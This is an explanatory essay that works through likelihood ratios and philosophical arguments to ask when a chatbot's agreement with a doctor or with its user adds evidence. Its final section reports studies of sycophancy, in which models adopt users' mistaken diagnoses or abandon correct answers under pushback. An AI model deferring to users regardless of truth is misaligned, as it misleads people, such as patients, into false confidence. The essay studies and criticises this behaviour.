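# Is an AI's verdict independent evidence? Agreement among people, experts and language models

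## What makes a second opinion further evidence?

A second opinion is a verdict on a question that someone else has already answered. People ask for one because agreement between two sources seems safer than the word of one. Many now ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 22% of US adults use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 34% use them for at least one health reason, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

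A doctor diagnoses a patient's persistent cough as asthma. The patient asks two chatbots, and both give the same answer. The patient now has three verdicts, meaning answers to a question that has a right answer. These could count as three opinions if the chatbots worked out the diagnosis for themselves, but they count as only one if the chatbots just repeated the doctor's. Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between, and with a few assumptions we can calculate where.

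### Odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose that half of all patients with these symptoms have asthma. Before the doctor speaks, the odds are then 1, or even. Evidence changes them by a simple rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose the doctor is right about 80% of patients with asthma and 80% of patients without it. The doctor then says "asthma" to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds rise from 1 to 4, a probability of 80%. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one such patient in a hundred had asthma, the same verdict would raise the probability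 to just 4%.

Both halves of the ratio are necessary. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, explains that to weigh a witness's report of an event, we need to know how likely the witness is to report it if it happened, and how likely if it did not. The second probability divided by the first is "a kind of lie factor", although it covers honest mistakes as well as lies. The doctor's factor is 0.25. A source with a factor of 1 would be useless, however confident it sounded, because it would be equally likely to give the same report either way.

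### A second verdict, given the first

The same rule applies to the first chatbot's verdict, except that the patient already knows what the doctor said. The ratio must therefore take the doctor's diagnosis as given and compare how probable the chatbot's agreement is if the patient has asthma with how probable it is if the patient does not.

Suppose the chatbot is also right 80% of the time and the two verdicts are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the patient has asthma, knowing one verdict doesn't help us predict the other. Whatever the doctor said, the chatbot then reports asthma in 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. Its ratio is also 4, so if it agrees that the patient has asthma, the odds rise to 16 and the probability to 94%. A third such verdict would raise the probability to more than 98%. Cournot (2019) worked out the case of agreeing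 witnesses in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*, a translation of a nineteenth-century treatise, on the assumption that the causes of one witness's errors are completely independent of the causes of the other's.

Good sources are never independent outright, because one's verdict always gives some hint of the other's. A doctor and a chatbot that judge separately, each right 80% of the time, will agree on about 68% of patients, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Two tossed coins would agree half the time. If each source were right 95% of the time, they would agree on more than 90% of patients. Frequent agreement is therefore no proof of copying, since two good sources agree often because both are often right. Conditional independence allows for this agreement but excludes a tendency to go wrong together.

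If the chatbot simply copies the doctor, it says "asthma" whenever the doctor does, whether or not the patient has asthma, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. The philosopher Alvin Goldman based a test for followers' opinions on this comparison. A chatbot that copies half the time and otherwise judges for itself adds some evidence, but less than one that always judges for itself. If the patient has asthma, it agrees with the doctor with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the patient does not, it still agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds from 4 to 6 and the probability to 86%.

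| The chatbot | Right about | Agrees with the doctor about | Likelihood ratio of its agreement | Probability of asthma if both say so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judges for itself | 80% of patients | 68% of patients | 4 | 94% |
| copies half the time | 80% of patients | 84% of patients | 1.5 | 86% |
| always copies | 80% of patients | 100% of patients | 1 | 80% |

All three chatbots are right equally often, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them, and a developer could truthfully advertise any of them as being as good as the doctor. But one would be quite useful to a patient who has already seen the doctor, while another would add nothing and would never reveal that the doctor was wrong.

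People do not reliably make this discount. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw what the system concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but participants who could see it followed the advice more, whether the advice was right or wrong. Seeing disagreement did not change their decisions. The participants' mistake is partly excusable, because agreement outside a laboratory usually does carry some information. The assessments also came from parts of one system, and people might treat separate advisers differently.

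The asthma example has only two possible answers, so it understates how strong the evidence from agreement can be. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, considers two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. If both were lying, they probably would not have invented the same story, so each testimony strengthens the other. Diagnoses can work in the same way. Suppose five illnesses were equally likely at the start, and wrong verdicts were spread evenly over the four wrong answers. A chatbot that judged for itself would then repeat a mistaken doctor's diagnosis only 5% of the time, and its agreement would have a ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16. In practice errors are not spread so evenly, because an illness that looks like asthma to a doctor may well look like asthma to a chatbot too.

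The same paper points out that one can evaluate two testimonies jointly by dividing the probability of receiving both if the claim is true by the probability of receiving both if it is false. For the doctor and the half-copying chatbot, this is 0.72/0.12 = 6, as before. Joint evaluation helps avoid double counting, which means treating verdicts that rest on a common source as separate evidence. A patient who multiplied the two separate ratios, 4 × 4, would get 94% instead of the correct 86%.

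With more verdicts, one can take each ratio in turn, given all the verdicts before it. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) gives an example from the case of Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom an American court convicted of murder in 1921. The analysis covers seven witnesses and takes the ratio for one, Wade, given the testimony of another, Pelser. The force of Wade's testimony depends in part on how credible Pelser was.

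If the patient's second chatbot also copies the doctor half the time, independently of the first, the odds of asthma are 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, or a probability of 90%. If it just repeats the first chatbot, the probability stays at 86%. The same three verdicts, word for word, could justify any probability from 80% to a little over 98%, depending on how much the chatbots copied.

### Dependence without copying

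Copying is only the simplest way for verdicts to depend on each other. Votes can be statistically dependent even when no voter influences another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a "tempting mistake" to think otherwise. The votes have common causes, because voters hear the same witnesses, share concepts and methods, and may sit in the same hot and noisy room. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that something in these common circumstances was misleading, and so that the others are wrong too. Two chatbots' verdicts can be dependent for the same reason, even if the chatbots have never communicated.

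Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish four probabilistic notions of independence and show that which of them holds depends on how surrounding factors, such as evidence that everyone sees, affect the people forming the opinions. The version in the asthma example fixes only the truth about the patient, which is often not enough to make opinions independent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that in many expert panels, and arguably in all courtroom cases, the most recent common cause of the votes is a shared body of evidence, which itself depends on the truth.

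Suppose the doctor and the chatbot both rely on the result of one breathing test, which is misleading for 10% of patients, and each separately reads it correctly seven times out of eight. Each is then right about asthma 80% of the time, as before, and neither copies the other. But when they agree, the chance that they are right is now 88% instead of 94%. More readers would not help much. If a thousand agreed, it would be practically certain what the test showed, but there would still be a 10% chance that the test was misleading. A different kind of test could reduce the uncertainty about the diagnosis more than all those readers could.

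What the chatbot looks at therefore matters as much as whether it agrees. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), on teams of AI agents that discuss a medical case, warns clinicians against treating repeated agreement as a second opinion. By its standard, a later agent gives clinical assurance only if it goes back to the scans or records and also adds something, for example by finding new evidence, identifying missing information or challenging an unsupported claim. This seems a little too strict. An agent that rereads a scan, finds nothing to add and agrees still provides some evidence if it would have been more likely to object had the first reading been wrong. Agreement from an agent that sees only the first reading, and has no knowledge of its own to test that reading against, provides no evidence.

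### How developers make a language model

A chatbot's training largely determines how far it shares causes of error with a doctor, its user or another chatbot. The developer first adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. At this stage the model learns what people tend to write. This helps the patient when medical authors are right about asthma, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat any mistakes they share.

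Public summaries of training data show that rival models are trained on some of the same text. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives developers a standard form for these summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including Common Crawl, a public repository of web pages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, reports the same size range and also lists Common Crawl. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for Gemini 3 Pro, mentions publicly available web documents without naming a collection. The categories are too broad for an outsider to work out what fraction of the text two models share.

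Predicting text does not by itself produce a helpful assistant, as the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains. In the next stage, people compare answers and say which they prefer, and further training pushes the model towards answers like the ones they chose. Anthropic, for example, engages crowd workers through data platforms to select preferred answers, among other tasks. The method suits aims that are easy to judge but hard to write down as a formula. However, a rater who does not know the right diagnosis can only reward the one that looks right.

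Developers also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or computer code. The reward depends on being correct, regardless of what people think, so this stage can teach a model things that its human sources got wrong. Few diagnoses can be checked automatically, however. Nor has this training replaced human ratings. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models trained this way, which work through a problem at length before answering, still use large amounts of human feedback.

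Finally, a model may learn from text that another model wrote, a practice called distillation. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra, along with unnamed specialized models, both its own and third parties'. Google used its Gemini 3 models in a similar way.

The chatbots in the patient's case could depend on their user, on human experts or on other models. If the patient typed in the doctor's diagnosis along with the symptoms, the chatbots may have repeated it, because a model that learned from ratings may lean towards whatever its user seems to believe. Even if the patient left the diagnosis out, the chatbots may have learned about asthma from the same textbooks and guidelines as the doctor, including any errors in them. The two chatbots may also have learned from the same web pages, or one may have learned from the other's answers. If the second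 chatbot learned its view of asthma entirely from the first, its agreement should not raise the patient's confidence above 94%, even if both chatbots are independent of the doctor.

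## Can an opinion that depends on another still add support?

Most advisers judge partly for themselves, but they also read each other's work, rely on people they trust and use the same methods. Philosophers disagree about how much agreement among such advisers is worth.

Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. One option is to see which of them more of the other experts agree with. Goldman gave two examples of how this can go wrong. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no support to his opinion. A rumour is no more credible coming from four people than from one if all four accepted it uncritically.

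Agreement among reliable people can fail to add support, just as agreement among people who spread rumours can. The guru's followers are exactly as reliable as he is, because they hold the same beliefs. If he is right 90% of the time, so are they. In a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess gets some weight. Goldman points out that every follower would then count as a further reason to believe the guru.

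### Goldman's argument

Let H be the claim in question. Someone who learns only that the guru believes H should multiply the odds of H by this likelihood ratio, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(guru believes H | H is true) / P(guru believes H | H is false)

Someone who learns that a follower believes H too should use this one instead:

P(both believe H | H is true) / P(both believe H | H is false)

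The probability that both believe H is the probability that the guru does, multiplied by the probability that the follower does given that the guru does. The ratio for both is therefore the guru's own ratio multiplied by

P(follower believes H | guru believes H and H is true) / P(follower believes H | guru believes H and H is false)

A blind follower always believes what the guru believes, so both of these probabilities are 1. They cancel, so the follower's belief adds no evidence beyond the guru's.

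The follower need not be blind for this to happen. Goldman uses the term "non-discriminating reflector" for anyone who is as likely to share the guru's belief when it is false as when it is true. That probability cancels out of the ratio whether it is high or low. Suppose the doctor in the asthma example, whose ratio is 4, has a colleague who endorses 40% of the doctor's asthma diagnoses, choosing them by mood. The ratio for the two together is (0.8 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.4), which is still 4. The colleague may seem independent-minded for rejecting most of the diagnoses, but the endorsements add no support.

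The second person's agreement adds support only if they are more likely to share the belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may form the belief without relying on the first, as when two people separately witness an event or run separate experiments. Or the second person may listen to the first one's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, find that they fail, and then agree. Either way, the second person could have avoided the first one's mistake. This requirement is much weaker than full conditional independence, and even the chatbot that copies the doctor half the time meets it.

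John Pollock suggested to Goldman that when we know nothing about how two experts reached their views, we may treat those views as independent until we have a reason not to. Goldman replied that people in one field are very often influenced by the same third person, and that a layperson can know this. His reply seems right, and it applies more strongly to language models, whose developers report training them on some of the same web pages.

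### Followers who choose whom to follow

David Coady objected in 2006 that even someone who uncritically repeats an expert can add support. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the debate, explain his reasoning with a weather forecast. Suppose several sensible people rely on the same meteorologist. They repeat the forecast whether it is right or wrong, so they look like non-discriminating reflectors. But they may have chosen this meteorologist for a good record, and people can judge meteorologists well without being good at forecasting themselves. Someone who knows little about the meteorologist can therefore learn from their choice.

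This effect can be large. Suppose that half of all doctors are right about 95% of patients and the other half about 65%, so that a doctor picked at random is right about 80%. A nurse cannot diagnose asthma but is a fair judge of doctors. The nurse trusts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones, and repeats whatever a trusted doctor says. If the patient has asthma, the probability that the doctor says so and the nurse repeats it is

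0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.445

If the patient does not have asthma, it is

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.055

The ratio is about 8 instead of 4, so from even odds, the probability of asthma is now 89% instead of 80%, even though the nurse never examined the patient. This support has a limit. If a thousand such nurses separately judged the doctor and all repeated the diagnosis, the patient could be practically certain that the doctor was good, but good doctors are still wrong 5% of the time.

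Coady concluded that Goldman's principle is false. As Alves and Posselt explain his view, Goldman was wrong to treat the probabilities as constant, because they measure what it is rational to believe on the evidence, and a follower's agreement is more evidence. This is a good objection to the idea that followers never count, but it doesn't refute Goldman's formula. For a patient who doesn't know how good the doctor is, the nurse has about a 56% chance of repeating a correct asthma diagnosis and only a 28% chance of repeating a mistaken one, because most mistakes come from poor doctors, whom the nurse usually ignores. The nurse therefore meets Goldman's condition, and the agreement is useful evidence. For a patient who already knows that the doctor is good, both figures are 80%, so the nurse is a non-discriminating reflector and adds nothing.

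A chatbot that searches the web and repeats what it finds on a page could add support as the nurse does. If it picks reliable pages more often than unreliable ones, its choice of a page is some evidence that the page is reliable, even if it cannot check any of the page's claims. A reader who already knew how reliable the page was would gain nothing from the repetition.

In 2013, Jennifer Lackey made a broader attack on the principle that an opinion adds no support if it depends completely on another. The philosopher Adam Elga had called a version of this principle "completely uncontroversial". Lackey argued that it fails to distinguish parroting a source from relying on it autonomously. Autonomous reliance involves assessing the source's reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the claim with one's existing beliefs.

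Alves and Posselt illustrate this with a case partly inspired by one of Lackey's. Two food analysts, Catarina and Daniel, disagree about whether a pizza contained gluten. Abigail, also an expert, was not there for the test, but she sides with Catarina, whom she knows and trusts. On Lackey's view, Abigail adds support even though her belief rests entirely on Catarina's word, because she would have noticed if the result clashed with what she knows about food analysis, she has evidence that Catarina is competent, and she takes responsibility for what she asserts. The first two reasons are good because they make Abigail less likely to agree with Catarina when Catarina is wrong. Taking responsibility would matter only if it made Abigail more careful.

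Lackey agreed that someone who repeats a source without thinking adds no support, but thought we can explain this without a principle about dependence. The principle concerns epistemic peers, by which Lackey meant people with equal evidence and equal ability to assess it. Someone who repeats a source without thinking is not forming beliefs rationally, and so is not a peer.

### Agreement that one could have predicted

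Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, accepts much of this but defends the principle. He points out that "peer" can mean someone equally rational or someone equally likely to be right. A student who copies every answer from a good classmate is less rational than the classmate but exactly as accurate. The copier is therefore a peer in the second sense but adds no support, so we still need a principle about dependence.

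His main example involves no copying. Suppose there are two rules for telling the sex of a chicken, one based on how it moves its head and the other on how it struts. Each rule is right for 90% of chickens, and nobody misapplies them. One person uses the head rule and judges a passing chicken to be female. Millions of people use the strut rule and judge it to be male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should think male and female equally likely. One rule must be wrong about this chicken, and since the rules are equally reliable, there are as many chickens that only the head rule gets wrong as chickens that only the strut rule gets wrong. If the onlooker had heard only from people using the strut rule, they should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether one person or a million had used it.

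All these people are rational and equally accurate, and each may have discovered the strut rule alone, so Lackey's explanation of parrots does not help here. Barnett notes that nothing changes if everyone knows both rules and happens to use one of them, which answers the possible objection that the two sides are not peers because they know different rules. The breathing test in the asthma example is similar, except that people could misread it.

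Anyone who knew the millions' method and heard one of their verdicts could have predicted the rest. Barnett defines one opinion as completely dependent on another if an observer who learned the second could, in advance, be certain of the first. "In advance" means setting aside what the person who holds the first opinion actually concluded, since otherwise every opinion we already know would count as predictable. It does not matter whether one opinion caused the other.

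Barnett applies the definition to an exam in which Chad copies from Beth, who is right five times out of six. If Chad double-checks her answers but never changes one, we can predict his answer from hers, and the checking is worthless. If he instead corrects half of her mistakes and leaves her correct answers alone, they agree on a right answer ten times in twelve and on a wrong one once in twelve. When they agree, they are then right 91% of the time, up from 83% for Beth alone. If Chad had worked separately and been as good as Beth, the figure would have been 96%. A user who asks a language model to check an answer therefore needs to know how often it flags wrong ones, because approval from a model that approves everything adds no support.

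The definition also explains the cases of the nurse and Abigail. Suppose Chad copies Beth only if he first judges her to be a reliable student. If we don't know what he decided, his agreement gives us new evidence, because it suggests that he judged her reliable. If we already know that he did, his agreement adds nothing more. Barnett remarks that Chad could then miss the exam, and his good opinion of Beth would support her answer just as much. The support comes from Chad's judgement of Beth, which is separate evidence from his answer.

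If Beth persuades Chad with an argument, Barnett would ask how likely Chad was to accept a good argument from her and how likely he was to accept a bad one. Chad's agreement adds little support if Beth is so charismatic that he would have accepted either, but it adds more if he likes to contradict her.

We should therefore also assess dependence one opinion at a time. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad copies Beth when she is most confident and otherwise works the problem out himself. His agreement then adds support only on the questions she is less sure about. A language model might likewise repeat a textbook on a common illness but work through the symptoms of a rare one, so a single figure for its independence could mislead.

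### A model that returns the majority view

An opinion can also depend on several others together without depending completely on any one of them. In Barnett's example, Dawn asks three reliable friends, Anna, Beth and Chad, who worked separately, and adopts the most popular answer. Anna's answer alone isn't enough to predict Dawn's with certainty. But anyone who knows all three friends' answers can work out Dawn's, so hearing it adds no further support.

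To see how useful Dawn's answer is to other people, suppose each friend is right five times out of six and the question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. Dawn is wrong only if at least two of her friends are wrong, so she is right 93% of the time, more often than any of them.

| What the listener already knows | Probability of Dawn's answer before hearing it | Probability after hearing it |
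|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 93% |
| Anna gave the same answer | 83% | 94% |
| Anna and Beth gave different answers | 50% | 83% |
| Anna and Beth both gave the same answer as Dawn | 96% | 96% |
| two friends gave this answer and one did not | 83% | 83% |
| all three friends gave this answer | 99% | 99% |

Dawn and her method are the same in every row, but her answer raises the probability by anywhere from 0 to 43 percentage points, depending only on what the listener already knows. Her disagreement can also be informative. If she and Anna give different answers, Beth and Chad must both have disagreed with Anna, and Dawn's answer is 83% likely to be right.

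A language model that returns the majority view of its training text resembles Dawn. A patient who has read nothing about asthma can learn a great deal from it, perhaps more than from any single author it learned from. A specialist who has read the same literature learns almost nothing, even though the answer is the same and just as likely to be right. Whether a model's verdict is independent evidence therefore depends on what the person receiving it already knows.

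A dependent opinion can also stop adding support later. Suppose a patient asks the model first and then reads the guidelines behind its answer. The answer was good evidence when it was all the patient had, but once the patient has read the guidelines, counting both would count the same evidence twice. Similarly, someone who had heard from Dawn and then from all three friends should be at most 99% confident.

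The comparison with Dawn makes a language model look more reliable than it is in one way, because her friends worked separately, while people who write about asthma read and copy each other. The majority view in the training text may come from only a few sources, which would make it less reliable than the view of an equally large majority who had worked separately. Dawn's friends had also answered the same question she was asked, but nobody has written about this particular patient. The model has to apply what it learned to a new case, and it could add a mistake or an insight of its own.

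A listener who hears only Dawn's answer also cannot tell whether the experts voted unanimously, which would justify 99% confidence, or two to one, which would justify 83%. A model that described how far the experts disagree would be more useful than one that gave only the most popular answer.

### Unpredictable but still worthless

Being hard to predict does not make an opinion valuable. In a case Barnett calls noisy copying, Chad rolls a die before each question. He gives the opposite of Beth's answer if he rolls a six and copies her otherwise. If Beth is right five times out of six and there are two possible answers, Chad is right 72% of the time. Someone who knows Beth's answer can't be sure what Chad's will be, but hearing it tells them only whether he rolled a six.

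Chad agrees with Beth five times out of six whether she is right or wrong, so he is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. An opinion that is completely predictable from another adds no support, but Chad's case shows that a partly unpredictable one may add none either. We need Goldman's ratio to tell whether the unpredictable part is related to the truth. The order in which we learn the opinions also matters. Chad's answer does not help someone who already has Beth's, but Beth's would help someone who has only Chad's. If she agrees with him, the probability that his answer is right rises from 72% to 83%. Barnett compares this to finding the original of a document after seeing a photocopy.

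Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so one model may give different answers to the same question. This makes the model less predictable, but to the extent that its answers differ by chance alone, they are like rolls of Chad's die.

Some kinds of dependence make agreement more valuable. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six but are never wrong on the same question, perhaps because each is strong where the other is weak. They agree on two thirds of questions, and whenever they agree they are right. Barnett admits that this extreme case is unrealistic but thinks that milder versions almost certainly occur. With two models, it could be useful to look for complementary strengths as well as avoid shared weaknesses.

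### Do autonomous experts agree more reliably?

If copying weakens the evidence from agreement, perhaps experts should avoid relying on each other's word. Dellsén (2020), in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that avoiding this reliance always has some benefit, although other considerations may outweigh it. His example is a doctor who gives a second opinion by setting aside the first doctor's diagnosis and reporting only what the symptoms and test results suggest. The second doctor may still privately think the first is probably right, because Dellsén asks experts to set aside their colleagues' opinions only when deciding what to report as experts, not when deciding what to believe. They may also listen to colleagues' arguments, as long as they evaluate the arguments themselves.

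Autonomy of this kind does not make the individual expert more accurate. An expert who is no better than a colleague would be right just as often by copying. The benefit, according to Dellsén, goes to everyone else, because agreement among autonomous experts is a better guide to the truth. He offers a proof that compares two groups of experts. He measures the dependence within a group by taking the probability that all its members accept H and dividing it by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. He then makes two assumptions to keep other things equal:

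- Each expert in one group has a counterpart in the other who is equally likely to accept H.
- If H is true, the two groups are equally likely to agree on it.

The first assumption implies that the more dependent group agrees on H more often overall. The second implies that none of this extra agreement occurs when H is true. It must therefore all occur when H is false, which makes the more dependent group's agreement weaker evidence for H.

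Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the mathematics but objects to the second assumption. We could keep the groups' expertise equal just as fairly by assuming that they are equally likely to agree on H if H is false, and the conclusion would then be the opposite.

Suppose H is true half the time, and two experts each accept it in 80% of cases when it is true and 20% when it is false. If they are conditionally independent, both accept it in 64% of cases when it is true and 4% when it is false, so their agreement makes H 94% probable. Now suppose the experts are more dependent, but each is as accurate as before. If both accept H in 64% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones, their agreement makes H only 86% probable. If both accept it in 70% of the true cases and 4% of the false ones, their agreement makes H 95% probable. The degree of dependence by Dellsén's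 measure is the same in these last two cases, but compared with independence, agreement is less trustworthy in the first and slightly more trustworthy in the second.

Dellsén also gives a version of the proof that allows the dependent group to be somewhat better at agreeing on truths, as long as the difference in dependence is large enough. Wright replies that this version also assumes what it needs to show. His criticism seems correct, because how strongly agreement supports a claim depends both on how dependent the experts are and on whether they tend to agree when they are right or when they are wrong.

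Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, but for a different reason. Experts know different things, and an expert who accepts a claim on a colleague's word leaves some of that knowledge unused. A group that examines a claim from more relevant points of view is less likely to accept it by mistake. Discussion makes the experts' conclusions more dependent, but it can also help them avoid mistakes, because two experts who explain their reasoning to each other may rule out alternatives that neither could have ruled out alone.

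As Wright acknowledges, this argument rests on a claim about how groups reason. It supports a more modest conclusion, that we have reason to expect autonomous groups to agree on fewer falsehoods. But a group that hardly ever agreed on anything would also agree on few falsehoods. The agreement of autonomous groups is better evidence only if the extra scrutiny reduces mistaken agreement by a larger proportion than it reduces agreement in general. This is plausible if the experts are competent, since good objections should stop more false claims than true ones.

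Autonomy is also of little use if the experts are all alike. Wright compares three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve with a mixed group of one such macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist. The mixed group is more likely to notice a mistake about a policy's effect on unemployment, however carefully the three macroeconomists think for themselves. Ten copies of one language model, each answering without seeing what the others said, would be fully autonomous by Dellsén's definition. But they would be like ten identical experts, whose separate verdicts Wright likens to checking the same evidence ten times.

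## Is the AI repeating the view its user gave it?

Language models tend to agree with the view their user has expressed, whether or not it is true, which researchers call sycophancy. A patient who tells a chatbot the doctor's diagnosis may therefore just hear it repeated. Sycophancy is the most direct way an AI's verdict can depend on a person's.

Suppose a user is 70% confident of a claim and says so. The AI agrees 95% of the time when the user is right and 70% of the time when the user is wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, so it should raise the user's confidence only to 76%. A user who treated the AI as a separate source that is right 90% of the time, and so endorses only 10% of the user's mistakes, would use a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and end up 95% confident.

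The same AI might be right nine times in ten when nobody tells it what they think. If it switched to the user's view in two thirds of the cases where they disagreed, it would agree with 97% of users who were right and 70% of those who were wrong, almost the same as in the example. An accuracy test whose questions never included a user's opinion would not reveal the problem.

### How the user's view gets in

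A model's answer depends on everything in its context, which includes the question, the earlier turns of the conversation and often stored notes about the user. The user's view can appear in any of these.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about both options, so a model's own preference cancelled out. Adding a statement such as "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

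The effect of a leading question depended on its wording. Many newer models agreed less often when the user said that Luna was the better choice, "right?", than when the user asked neutrally. But nearly every model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", by 27 points on average. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less with "right?" and 14 points more with "maybe?". So a user who sees a model resist one leading question can't assume that it will resist their opinion when they phrase it differently.

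Earlier turns in a conversation can affect an AI's verdict because the user may have objected to its first answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which pushback such as "Are you sure?" made chat models abandon 10% to 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. Stored memory can also give the AI a view that the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles of users were associated with further increases in agreement, with exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout.

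*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) showed that models would endorse a user's plainly wrong sums. Researchers disagree about how much of such sycophancy comes from training on human ratings. An early study by Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to raters who rewarded agreement, as *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a 2022 experiment in which models echoed users' opinions before any training on ratings. Parikh's tests of four openly published training pipelines suggest that both earlier and later training contribute. Later training increased agreement with a stated preference in all four. In one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, stating a preference had an effect of 19 points before a stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and 42 points after it.

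### How often do current models change their verdicts?

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases, with another model playing the patient. The tested model first listed its five most likely diagnoses. The patient then insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis for three turns, without adding any symptoms. On average, the models made the patient's diagnosis their first choice in 23% of conversations, and in 32% when it was a close alternative to the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models behind the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT, adopted the close alternative less often, in 11% and 16% of conversations.

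These two figures are encouraging. If Claude Sonnet 5 also endorsed 80% of patients' correct diagnoses, its agreement would have a ratio of about 7.5. But arguing with a model did harm even when the model did not give in. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its first choice in 42% of the conversations about close alternatives, usually to a diagnosis that was neither its original choice nor the patient's. When a patient only expressed doubt, without naming an illness, the models changed their first choice 65% of the time on average. On exam-style cases, three turns of pressure towards a close alternative made every model less accurate, by 11 to 32 points. The simulated patients used more clinical detail than most people would, so real patients might have less effect, or more. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

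Users need to know how often a model accepts their correct suggestions as well as their mistaken ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, in which pushback turns a right answer into a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, in which pushback turns a wrong answer into a right one. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models difficult multiple-choice questions and added a sentence in which the user endorsed an answer that the model would otherwise have rejected. The user was right on half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 switched to the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 switched 78% of the time.

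To see what such rates would mean for a user who is 70% confident, suppose a question has two possible answers. Suppose also that each model is right 90% of the time when it hears no opinion, and that it gives way equally often whether the user is right or wrong.

| How often the model gives way when contradicted | Agrees with users who are right | Agrees with users who are wrong | Likelihood ratio | Confidence its agreement justifies |
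|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 90% | 10% | 9 | 95% |
| 21% (as Claude Opus 5 did) | 92% | 29% | 3.2 | 88% |
| 78% (as Claude Sonnet 5 did) | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 74% |
| always | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% |

In the last row, the model is a non-discriminating reflector of its user, meaning that it repeats the user's view whether that view is true or false. The middle rows are only illustrations, because the rate at which a model adopts its user's view varies so much with the task. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely adopted a patient's wrong diagnosis but usually gave way on multiple-choice questions that it had to answer with a single letter. The rate also doesn't separate two reasons a model may keep its answer, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes. The model may give the user's opinion little weight, or it may have been very sure of its answer to begin with.

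Shapira and colleagues also tested why models defer to users. The models followed false claims from experts, textbooks and other sources as well as from users, and they did so more often when the prompt described the source as more accurate. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference. This suggests that on factual questions, models are sycophantic largely because they treat the user's word as stronger evidence than it is. The cause may be different for personal questions. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models that judged a user's conduct wrong in an independent evaluation often didn't say so when replying to that user.

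A model could mislead its user even if it gave the user's opinion exactly the right weight. Suppose the model's own information makes a claim 40% likely, and it learns that a user who is right 70% of the time believes the claim. The correct odds are (0.4/0.6) × (0.7/0.3) = 1.56, a probability of 61%, so the model can truthfully answer that the claim is probably true. The user hears agreement and becomes more than 70% confident, but the model agreed only because it had already counted the user's opinion. The user should have become less confident, because the model's own information was evidence against the claim.

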